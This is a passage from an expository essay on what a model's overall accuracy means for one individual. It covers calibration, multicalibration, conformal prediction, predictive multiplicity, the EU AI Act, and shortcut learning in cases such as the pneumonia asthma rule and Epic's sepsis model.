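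Correlated inputs cause another problem. Suppose income and rent rise and fall closely together, and two models are equally accurate, one relying mainly on income and the other on rent. The 2026 preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of the inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete all at once. A complete ranking has to put either income or rent first, and if it is also stable, it has to give the same order for both models, so it must be wrong about one of them.

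The core proof takes four lines, and the preprint includes a computer-checked version. It also gives a formula for how uneven the credit can become in models made of boosted decision trees. In the idealised case the ratio is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between two inputs, so at a correlation of 0.9 one input gets more than five times the credit of the other. The preprint corrects this formula against experiments. The uneven credit matters to the woman because, if the bank retrains its model next month, the letter might give her rent as the reason instead of her income, even though neither her file nor the model's accuracy has changed.

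A bank could avoid this problem by not ranking every factor. It could tell the applicant that income and rent counted together and that it cannot meaningfully separate their effects. That explanation would be more honest than most charts, and probably more useful to her.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Even a partly unfaithful explanation might be useful if it helped doctors or loan officers notice when a model is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in 2023. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

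Some of the AI predictions came from a sound model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to find pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. Roughly half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, these maps marked irrelevant areas, which an attentive clinician might have taken as a warning.

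| Change in clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, and that difference could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this way, so training might improve the result. The study used written cases and only one type of explanation, so it does not show how doctors would do with a points table or a counterfactual. But it did test what people hope explanations will do, and the heat maps mostly failed to do it.

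A later experiment suggests that a clearer explanation can make people follow good advice without protecting them from bad advice. Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) showed 220 physicians chest X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some physicians saw the relevant area marked on the image, while others saw an explanation based on similar past cases. The type of explanation made a clear difference only when the advice was correct, with 92.8% of diagnoses right for the marked area and 85.3% for the past cases. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%.

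Tirtha Chanda and colleagues got a similar result with 116 dermatologists in 2024. Explanations in dermatologists' own terms made them more confident in their melanoma diagnoses and more trusting of the system, but not significantly more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did. These experiments give some support to Hatherley and colleagues' hope that readable systems would get doctors to act on good advice, but they also bear out the worry that doctors will act more willingly on bad advice too.

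Readable models are not obviously better at helping people catch mistakes. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Participants who saw a short, readable formula could predict the model's output better than those who saw a black box. But they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, seemingly because they had too much information to take in.

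These were members of the public considering apartments they had never seen. The refused woman, by contrast, has only one file to check and knows most of what should be in it. If the table in her letter shows an unpaid phone bill that was never hers, she can spot the mistake without being good at judging models.

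## What overall accuracy says about one person

When the bank tells the refused woman that its model is 90% accurate, she may mistake that figure for the chance that it judged her correctly. Given that she was refused, the chance is 50%, because half of the 1,200 refused applicants would have repaid. For an approved applicant, it is 8,400 in 8,800, or about 95%. The 90% is a weighted average of these two figures, and it is closer to 95% because most applicants get approved. It would be the right figure for her only if nothing else were known about her, not even that the model had refused her.

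The 50% is the figure for people the model refused. She also belongs to many other groups, each with its own figure, so 50% is not obviously her chance either.

### One person in many groups

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. To estimate a probability from past cases, one has to choose a group of similar cases (the reference class), and different groups give different answers. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Suppose the first is 10% and the second 40%. Both figures are correct, but each leaves out something relevant. A good estimate would combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the exam, but Dawid warns that it is far from obvious how.

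Always using the narrowest group does not solve the problem. Dawid gives the example of Sam, whose life insurer wants to know the risk that he will die within a year. The insurer can look at people who share Sam's age, sex, smoking habits and diet, but each further detail shrinks the group, as it did with Cen and Raghavan's borrowers, until only Sam is left and there is nobody to learn from. There is also little evidence that the estimated risk would stabilize as the group shrinks.

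Using a cruder group can be costly, though. Hardt and Recht recount that in 1692 King William III of England sold annuities at fourteen times the annual payout, whatever the buyer's age, which was too cheap for the young and too expensive for the old. Pricing by age from Halley's table was a clear improvement, but the table gave every forty-year-old in Breslau the same odds of survival, whether they were healthy or dying.

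Doctors have the same difficulty with risk calculators. Stern (2010) observes in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that valid methods that use different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks. Both calculators may have passed every test, so a patient who gets two different answers can't conclude that one of them is faulty.

Researchers disagree about whether there is a true figure that the bank is failing to find. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that all the main theories of probability face versions of the reference class problem, not just those that define probability as a frequency. Treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't remove the problem, according to *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), because one still has to ask which facts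 should constrain the belief. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) instead argues that models construct probabilities rather than discover them, and concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem".

If that is right, nobody has to look for the woman's one true risk. But the bank refuses everyone whose estimated risk is 0.3 or above, so it still has to choose a figure for her, and that choice can determine whether she gets the loan.

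### Why calibration does not choose the group

Models that give the woman different risks can all be calibrated, so calibration can't show which figure is right for her. A model that gives everyone a 10% risk is calibrated, as noted earlier. So is a model that gives 50% to the 1,200 refused applicants and about 4.5% to the other 8,800, because 600 of the 1,200 and 400 of the 8,800 would default. The bank's more detailed score, which puts her at 42%, could also be calibrated.

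| Calibrated model | The woman's risk | Result at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every applicant | 10% | Approved |
| One score for refusals, one for approvals | 50% | Refused |
| The bank's detailed score | 42% | Refused |

The detailed score is more useful than the other two because it separates applicants better. But more detail could change the result again. Suppose exactly 100 applicants in the test set score 0.42 and 42 of them default, so the score is calibrated at that value. Of the 50 who have never missed a payment, 12 (24%) default. Of the other 50, 30 (60%) default. The woman has never missed a payment, so by the bank's rule it should lend to her.

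Dawid makes a similar point with weather forecasters in a place where it rains on alternate days. One forecaster always says 50%. Another says 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are calibrated. To tell them apart, one has to check their forecasts on chosen subsets of days, such as every second day. It always rains on those days, but the first forecaster still says 50%.

He then makes the test as demanding as possible by requiring the forecasts to match the outcomes on every subset that one could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. Any two forecasters who have the same information and pass this test must come to agree in the long run. This seems to recover individual risks from the frequencies of groups, but the result holds only in the limit. One could change the forecasts for any finite number of days without failing the test, so the result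 doesn't determine the probability for any particular day or applicant. Also, no general method produces forecasts that are sure to pass.

Even in the limit, the figures depend on what the forecaster knows. "Her risk is 42%" is short for "her risk is 42%, given these inputs", and somebody with more information could properly reach a different figure. Dawid thinks forecasters should be judged by how well their forecasts match outcomes, not by how close they come to the objective individual risks, because "there are no such things!" He also thinks it can be sensible to use less information than one has, since forecasts based on a few simple facts are easier to check. For example, a statute could specify which facts count in a parole decision. A prisoner might then appeal on the ground that the statute left out something relevant about him, but he would have to make the case for including it.

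### Calibration in many groups at once

Developers can make a systematic version of the check that separated applicants with and without missed payments. In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall. The developers list the groups in advance. These groups may overlap and might include people under 30, people who have never missed a payment, and people who moved recently.

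An algorithm then searches for a group and a score at which predictions and outcomes differ. In the example, it would find the fifty applicants with a clean record and a score of 0.42, lower their score to 0.24, and look for the next mismatch. If it moves the scores of a share *s* of all applicants by the gap *d*, the model's average squared error falls by

*s* × *d*²

Here that is 0.005 × 0.18², or about 0.00016. The error can't fall below zero, so if the algorithm ignores very small groups and very small gaps, it has to stop after a limited number of corrections.

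The result is a guarantee about groups. Suppose the woman scores 0.24 and belongs to forty of the listed groups. In each of those groups, 24% of the people with that score default, give or take a stated tolerance. The bank's score can no longer be right overall but consistently too harsh on young people, provided that young people are on the list and there are enough of them to measure.

This partly solves the reference class problem, because the bank doesn't have to choose one of the forty groups and ignore the rest. But the guarantee doesn't cover groups that nobody listed, or her as an individual. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, note that a model perfectly calibrated for every possible group, including groups of one, would have to give the true individual probabilities. Checking such a model would require observing many applicants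 with every possible combination of inputs, which is infeasible for any realistic file. With the data available in practice, two models can be multicalibrated on the same groups and still disagree substantially about many individuals.

They use rain to show how little we can learn from outcomes. Every day might have a 50% chance of rain. Or God might have picked half of all days at random, before the start of time, to be certainly wet and left the others certainly dry. A record of wet and dry dates would look the same either way, so nobody could learn from it whether tomorrow's chance of rain is 50% or is either 0% or 100%.

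### Ranges that are right on average

A model can give a range instead of a single figure, with a guarantee of how often the range will contain the true value. The usual method is conformal prediction. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) use an example to explain what this method can guarantee: a doctor tells a patient to expect a drug to lower her blood pressure by 10 to 15 units.

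In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. Train any model on part of the data.
2. Run it on patients it has not seen, say 99 of them, and record how far off each prediction was.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, say 2.5 units.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus 2.5.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, her error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This is true even if the model is poor, because a poor model produces wide ranges. It also requires no assumption about how blood pressure depends on age or anything else.

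However, the 95% is an average over patients. Suppose 4% of patients are under 25, and the ranges are always wrong for them but right for 99% of everyone else. The overall figure is still 0.96 × 99%, or about 95%. Barber and colleagues point out that it doesn't comfort a patient to know that somebody else's very precise prediction makes up for her inaccurate one.

Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that without further assumptions no method can usefully guarantee 95% for each patient separately. The rough reason is that if the measurements are fine enough, nobody in the records matches the patient exactly. Two possible worlds could then differ only for people with almost exactly her measurements, with the drug lowering their blood pressure by 12 units in one world and raising it by 40 in the other. The records almost certainly contain no such person, so they look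 the same in both worlds, and the method gives the same range. To be reliable in both, the range has to include a fall of 12 and a rise of 40. The same argument works for any other change, so the range has to be infinitely wide on average.

The argument does not apply to measurements so coarse that many patients share them. It also fails if similar patients respond similarly, which is often a reasonable assumption. But anyone relying on that assumption has to justify it for this drug and this patient, and the 95% success rate is not enough to do so.

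Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. A crude way to meet it is to use ranges that are right for 99.5% of patients overall. Even if all the failures fall in one such group, they are 0.5% of all patients and so at most 5% of the group. These ranges can be extremely wide. Their main theorem shows that no method can produce substantially narrower ranges, because "every group" includes collections of people who have nothing in common except that the predictions fail for them.

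It does work to name the groups beforehand, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, and sort the errors within each one. A patient who belongs to several groups gets the widest of their ranges. If the collection of groups is too rich for the amount of data, the ranges become useless again. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes later research that pursues other weakened versions of the individual guarantee, or improves the ranges in practice while still guaranteeing only the average. Conformal prediction and multicalibration can therefore both offer the woman a guarantee about groups that somebody has listed and measured, but not one about her alone.

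### Equally accurate models, opposite decisions

The bank could have trained a different model. Suppose a second team builds Model B, which has the same test results as the existing Model A. Out of 10,000 applicants, each model refuses 600 who would repay and approves 400 who would default, for a total of 1,000 errors.

The two accuracy figures don't show how often the models disagree. If both models are wrong about the same 1,000 people, they agree about everyone, but if they are never wrong about the same person, they disagree about 2,000 people. In that extreme case, Model B would approve 1,000 of the 1,200 applicants whom Model A refuses.

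Real models usually share many of their errors. Suppose that A and B share 700, leaving each with 300 of its own. They then disagree about 600 people, and each is correct for exactly half of them. Any two equally accurate models that give yes-or-no answers will show this even split, because every disagreement is an error by one of them and they make the same number of errors. If the woman is one of the 600, the 90% is no longer a good guide to her case, because over that group the bank would do equally well by tossing a coin to choose between A and B.

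This is known as predictive multiplicity. The statistician Leo Breiman described it in 2001 as the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Researchers call the collection of nearly equally good models the Rashomon set.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun used ProPublica's data on COMPAS to measure how often models of similar accuracy disagree about the same person. They compared the most accurate linear model with others whose accuracy was within one percentage point of it. One of these models gave a different prediction from the best model for more than 17% of people, and 44% of people would have received a different prediction from at least one of them. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues retrained models on resampled versions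 of standard data sets and found that some people's predictions varied so much that they were effectively arbitrary.

### A disagreement figure for each person

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose to report this disagreement for each person. Their procedure works with any type of model:

1. Choose a type of model, such as decision trees, and find the most accurate version.
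2. Train many more models of the same type, each with different settings and on a different random resample of the training data.
3. Keep those whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best.
4. Run the person's file through all of them and count the votes.

A person's conflict ratio is the number of votes on the losing side divided by the number of models. If 130 of 200 models refuse the woman and 70 approve her, her conflict ratio is 70/200, or 0.35. The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. The bank can calculate it for a new applicant without knowing whether she will repay.

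For a whole data set, they use δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen number δ. Suppose at least one model gives a different decision in 3,000 of the bank's 10,000 cases, but the conflict ratio is above 0.4 in only 400. The 0-ambiguity is then 30% and the 0.4-ambiguity is 4%. The second figure is more informative about arbitrary decisions, because a different decision from one model out of 200 is little reason for doubt.

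Most of their experiments test ways to find the disagreement without training an enormous number of models. They first used artificial data in which half of the cases had effectively random labels, so the models should have split evenly on those cases. When 10,000 decision trees with different settings all learned from the same 8,000 examples, they agreed far too often. Only 200 trees came close to the right amount of disagreement when each learned from its own resample of 800 examples. Varying the training data evidently mattered more than training many models.

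The same was true of American census data on about 1.8 million people, where the task was to predict who had a job. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 253 trees for each of six ways of varying the data. Training every tree on the same sample revealed the fewest contested cases, and resampling worked about as well as drawing fresh data each time. The researchers also checked the procedure against TreeFarms, an algorithm that lists every sufficiently good small decision tree. On the COMPAS data, TreeFarms found more than two million trees, and at least two of them gave different predictions for 52% of people. The retraining procedure had found disagreement for 48% with only 500 models.

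These figures depend on how much less accurate than the best model another model can be and still count as comparable. In the census experiment, the best tree was right 77.6% of the time and the margin was ten percentage points, so a tree that was right 67.6% of the time counted. Few banks would call those two trees comparable, and a much worse model can be expected to disagree with the best one. For neural networks and boosted trees on the same data, the margin was two points. In the comparison with TreeFarms, it was five points, on a score that also penalised larger trees. The 52% therefore doesn't mean that half of all COMPAS predictions are arbitrary.

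A more basic problem is that models can agree and still be wrong. Suppose all 200 models give the woman a risk between 0.38 and 0.45. They all refuse her, so her conflict ratio is 0, although she is more likely to repay than to default. Another applicant might get scores between 0.295 and 0.305. The models nearly agree about his risk, but his conflict ratio could be close to 0.5 because the threshold is in the middle of that range. The ratio is good evidence of whether the choice of model affected a decision. Frohnapfel and colleagues call it a measure of individual performance, which seems too strong. They acknowledge that a ratio of 0 may only mean that nobody trained a model that would have decided differently.

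### Accuracy "for specific persons"

Frohnapfel and colleagues think that the EU's AI Act already requires something of this kind. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and the Act counts many systems that control access to essential services as high-risk, including credit-scoring systems. The Act does not define accuracy, but the European Commission has asked the bodies that write the technical standards to understand it as a system's ability to perform its task, not merely as the share of correct answers on a test.

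Their argument depends on two other provisions. The technical documentation a provider prepares for the authorities must cover "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons" as well as the overall level. The instructions for the organisations that will use the system must describe, "when appropriate", its performance regarding specific persons. They conclude that an overall figure isn't enough, and that the provider could meet these duties by supplying a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for anyone the system is used on. They also advise users to have a person look at highly contested cases, though they say the Act doesn't require this.

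The paper's quotations leave out the words "or groups of persons", which follow "specific persons" in both provisions. Because of those words, a bank that reported its model's accuracy separately for different age groups could plausibly say it had complied. The documentation also has to exist before the system goes into use, when nobody knows who will apply for a loan. Frohnapfel and colleagues themselves doubt that it would make much sense for a provider to assess specific individuals at that stage, which is partly why they suggest a tool instead of a report.

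The provisions therefore give good support to the demand for more than one overall figure, but much weaker support to a duty to report on each individual. The standards that would settle the question in practice were unfinished when the paper appeared. Standards writers now have more time, because the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

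### Whether the disagreement can be removed

Roth and colleagues argue that large disagreements between models need not last, because developers can use them to improve the models. Suppose Model A gives 1,000 applicants an average risk of 20% and Model B gives them 40%. If 38% of the group default, Model A's average is 18 points too low, and raising its scores for these people by that amount makes it more accurate. The developers then look for the next large group on which the models disagree, and continue until the two give almost the same scores to almost everyone.

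Two models that disagree widely therefore can't both be as good as possible. On this account, predictive multiplicity persists because developers restrict themselves to one family of models, such as small decision trees, and the corrected model may fall outside that family. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), Roth and Tolbert conclude that making many predictions reduces the reference class problem. Two estimates for a single prediction can be equally well supported, with no way to decide between them, but when there are thousands of predictions, the cases where the estimates disagree form a group on which to test them.

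Roth and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem for one person. The process leads models to agree, but not necessarily on the truth, and they still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine that the models agree to within one percentage point for 99% of people, and that a man called Kasey is in the remaining 1%. They can tell him nothing about his true probability, but they can say that cases like his are rare enough for an institution to send them to a panel of experts, or to use whichever score is more favourable to the person.

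The bank would find the process hard to carry out because it requires knowing how the disputed applicants turn out, which the bank never learns about the people it refuses. Two models can also agree closely on scores and still make different decisions. If A gives an applicant 0.295 and B gives him 0.305, the scores differ by only 0.01, but A approves him and B refuses him because the cutoff lies between the two scores.

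Another response is to train many models and average their scores, or let them vote. HART already does this with its 509 trees. The result depends less on chance in a single training run, which helps people whose cases would otherwise go either way. But a vote of 255 to 254 is still nearly a toss-up, even if the software reports only the winner. And if none of the models has data on an applicant's hidden debts, averaging them won't help.

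The bank could also withhold the models' predictions when they disagree. Cooper and colleagues proposed an algorithm that combines many models and gives no answer when the prediction would be arbitrary. With Models A and B, this would send 600 applicants to a loan officer. On the other 9,400, the models would still make the 700 errors they share. Their accuracy would rise only from 90% to about 92.6%, because most of each model's errors are in cases where the two agree. The loan officer would have to be right about more than half of the 600 to improve on either model.

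It would be simpler to give all 600 the benefit of the doubt, as Roth and colleagues suggest for Kasey. If the disputed errors divide in the same proportion as all the errors, 360 of these people would repay and 240 would default. That 40% default rate is above the bank's break-even point of 30%, so the bank would lose money on the group. It might accept that loss for 1% of its applicants but not for 6%.

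### Whether it has to be removed

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not a moral concern in itself, except in special circumstances. An employer choosing between two equally good candidates may choose on a whim, and the loser has no obvious complaint. Creel and Hellman worry about arbitrariness on a large scale. If many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, one quirk can shut a person out of many opportunities.

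On this view, some disagreement between models is welcome, just as applicants benefit when loan officers have different blind spots. If twenty banks reconciled their models using Roth and colleagues' method, the models would become more accurate, but the banks would also tend to refuse the same good customers. Frohnapfel and colleagues, citing work by Shira Gur-Arieh and Christina Lee, likewise accept that variation in outcomes is not necessarily bad and can promote diversity.

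This seems right about what the woman can demand. She cannot insist that the bank use Model B merely because it would have approved her, since someone approved by Model A could insist on Model A for the same reason. But if 90 of 200 equally accurate models would have given her the loan, the bank would mislead her by saying that the data showed she was too great a risk, because the refusal depended on which of those models the bank chose.

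The bank is also accountable for that choice. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that when many models are about equally accurate, developers can choose one for other qualities, such as fairness or readability, without losing accuracy. If one of the 200 models is a short points table, Rudin's objection to opaque models applies.

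## High accuracy reached for the wrong reasons

A model can also give the right answer for a reason that nobody would accept. Such an answer relies on what researchers call a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right label in the data but has nothing to do with the question the model is meant to answer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks in the photographs. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they thought were cancerous.

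An ordinary test can't reveal that a model is accurate for the wrong reasons. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, half of them of cancers, and doctors have inked 450 of the cancers and 50 of the harmless moles. A model that looks only for ink is right 900 times, or 90%. If the developers set aside 200 photographs at random for testing, about 90% of the cancers among them will have ink and about 90% of the moles will not, so the model will again be right about 90% of the time. A larger test set from the same source would only measure this figure more precisely. But in a clinic where doctors haven't inked any lesions, the model would call every lesion harmless and miss every cancer.

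The 90% figure is still correct for photographs from that source. People who put accuracy first can say that the developers should have tested the model on photographs from other sources, and their critics can say that somebody should have examined its internal workings. Looking at how people found the fault in the best-known cases helps show which remedy works.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that neural networks made the best predictions. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum of the inputs. (AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and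 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

The researchers also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, when the researchers asked the doctors about this, the doctors said they considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent home some of the people who most needed hospital care.

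The researchers found the fault by reading a different model from the one they had hoped to use. They inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same records, which is plausible because logistic regression had learned it too. They could have repaired this fault, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also have survived more often because they received extra care, in which case a network would advise against admitting them.

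Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to train and test a readable additive model. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave lower risks to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason, and researchers on the original project had noticed neither of these patterns. The model's AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the five methods they compared, so making it readable did not reduce its accuracy.

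But reading the model did not show why its age curve jumps at 86. Doctors might treat very old patients differently, or the jump might be an accident of the fitting. Caruana and colleagues suggest training on another sample to see whether the jump persists.

### London's reply

London denies that the prediction in this case was biased. Under the care that hospitals were giving, patients with asthma did die less often, so a low score for asthma is correct if the aim is to find the people most likely to die despite standard care. How patients would do without that care is a separate, causal question, and the records are a poor guide to it for many patients, not only those with asthma. He concludes from the case that a model should be used only for the decisions on which someone has tested it. He adds that readable models carry their own risk, because people may mistake a plausible association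 for a cause.

To illustrate his point with invented figures, suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, 25% would die without it, and 11% of all other patients die. A model that gives the two groups risks of 5% and 11% is calibrated on the hospital's records. But the 5% applies only to patients who get intensive care, so if the hospital treats it as a reason to send people with asthma home, 25% of them will die.

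London is right about the prediction, but the project built its models intending to use the predictions to decide on admissions. Somebody could have noticed the mismatch without inspecting any model, by asking what care the patients in the records had received, but by Caruana's account nobody asked until an odd rule prompted them to.

London also wants a prospective trial before routine use. A trial would address the right question, but some patients might die before it revealed the danger, and the overall result might still not show it. If 100 of 2,000 patients had asthma and the model sent them all home, there would be 20 extra deaths on the figures above. If the model also prevented 20 deaths among the other patients, the total would be the same as under ordinary care. To find the extra deaths, the researchers would have to look at patients with asthma separately, which means they would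 already have to suspect a problem.

Caruana and colleagues propose that experts redraw the model's asthma term so that it raises the predicted risk. The edited model would normally score worse on the old records, because people with asthma did survive more often in them. A developer who chose between the two versions by test accuracy would therefore choose the original, which is dangerous for patients with asthma.

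The case is good evidence that developers and doctors should be able to read a model that helps decide who gets treatment. It is weaker evidence that patients are owed an explanation, because researchers and doctors, not patients, recognised the problem, and they did so by looking at a rule for everyone rather than at one patient's results.

### A network that could tell hospitals apart

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained one network on images from both Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. They then tested the network on new images from both places and from Indiana.

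| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on images from the two hospitals together than on images from either alone. Knowing which hospital an image came from helps a lot, but only when the images are mixed. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861.

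That figure can be checked roughly. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. In a random pair with one image of each kind, ranking by hospital alone gives the right order about 74% of the time (0.92 × 0.80). In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and AUC counts each tie as half. The total is an AUC of about 0.86.

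To test whether the difference between hospitals was responsible, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 on new images from the same two hospitals but lowered it to 0.641 on the Indiana images.

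All this evidence came from testing and from experiments on the training data. Heat maps later helped show how a network could recognise the hospital. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image were one clue, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital by themselves. Splitting the original test set by hospital would also have shown that something was wrong, even without the images from Indiana.

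The outside test was less decisive than it may look. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on images from just one of the two hospitals also did about as well on the Indiana images as on new images from that hospital.

Keeping a model in one hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. A network could tell Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they went through the images by hand.

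### The same fault in COVID-19 models

Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so an image's source almost always revealed whether the patient had COVID-19. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee studied networks trained on such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The networks did well on new images from the same collections but much worse on images from other hospitals.

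DeGrave and his co-authors used explanation methods as well as outside tests. Heat maps marked the regions that influenced a network's output, and a second method altered X-rays so that the network would classify them as positive or negative. This method changed features such as lettering on the image and the patient's position. They concluded that outside testing is not enough, because a shortcut may work just as well in the next hospital, and that developers should have to use explanation methods before anyone deploys such a system.

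This case gives the strongest support of any here to after-the-fact explanations. But the heat maps helped researchers who already suspected shortcuts and had time to examine many images. In Jabbour's experiment, similar maps gave little protection to clinicians with one patient in front of them.

A fall in accuracy is not always enough to identify its cause. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which had also supplied its training images, and 0.67 on the second. The drop is reason enough to distrust the 0.76, but we cannot tell from the two figures alone whether the model used a shortcut, or whether the patients or the disease had changed.

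### An alarm that followed the doctors

Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that scores inpatients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's own documents.

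Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* adds that, at the alert level Michigan used, the model caught 33% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis and 12% of its alerts were correct. That means it alerted staff to about 7,000 patients, of whom roughly 840 had sepsis, and missed about 1,700 others who had it.

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains the difference in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic "isn't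 wrong in their analysis", because the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. As with asthma, the developer's figure could be correct without measuring what mattered to a hospital.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the timing more closely, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They changed only which of the model's predictions they counted.

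| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 |
| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Those that also came before clinicians ordered any relevant test or treatment | 0.47 |

The model did slightly worse than guessing at the point where a warning would have been most useful. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. A patient's record also contains less information early in a stay, which may explain part of the drop. Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients.

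To find this fault, people only had to ask when a prediction stops being useful. They didn't have to look inside the model or test it in another hospital, though looking inside might have led them to ask sooner. The model is a logistic regression, so someone with the formula could have seen that it used antibiotics to predict sepsis. Epic kept the formula to itself, so the model was opaque because of secrecy, Burrell's first kind of opacity, rather than complexity.

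Epic's second version is harder to interpret but performs better. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the model also learns from Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians had acted, the range was still 0.80 to 0.90.

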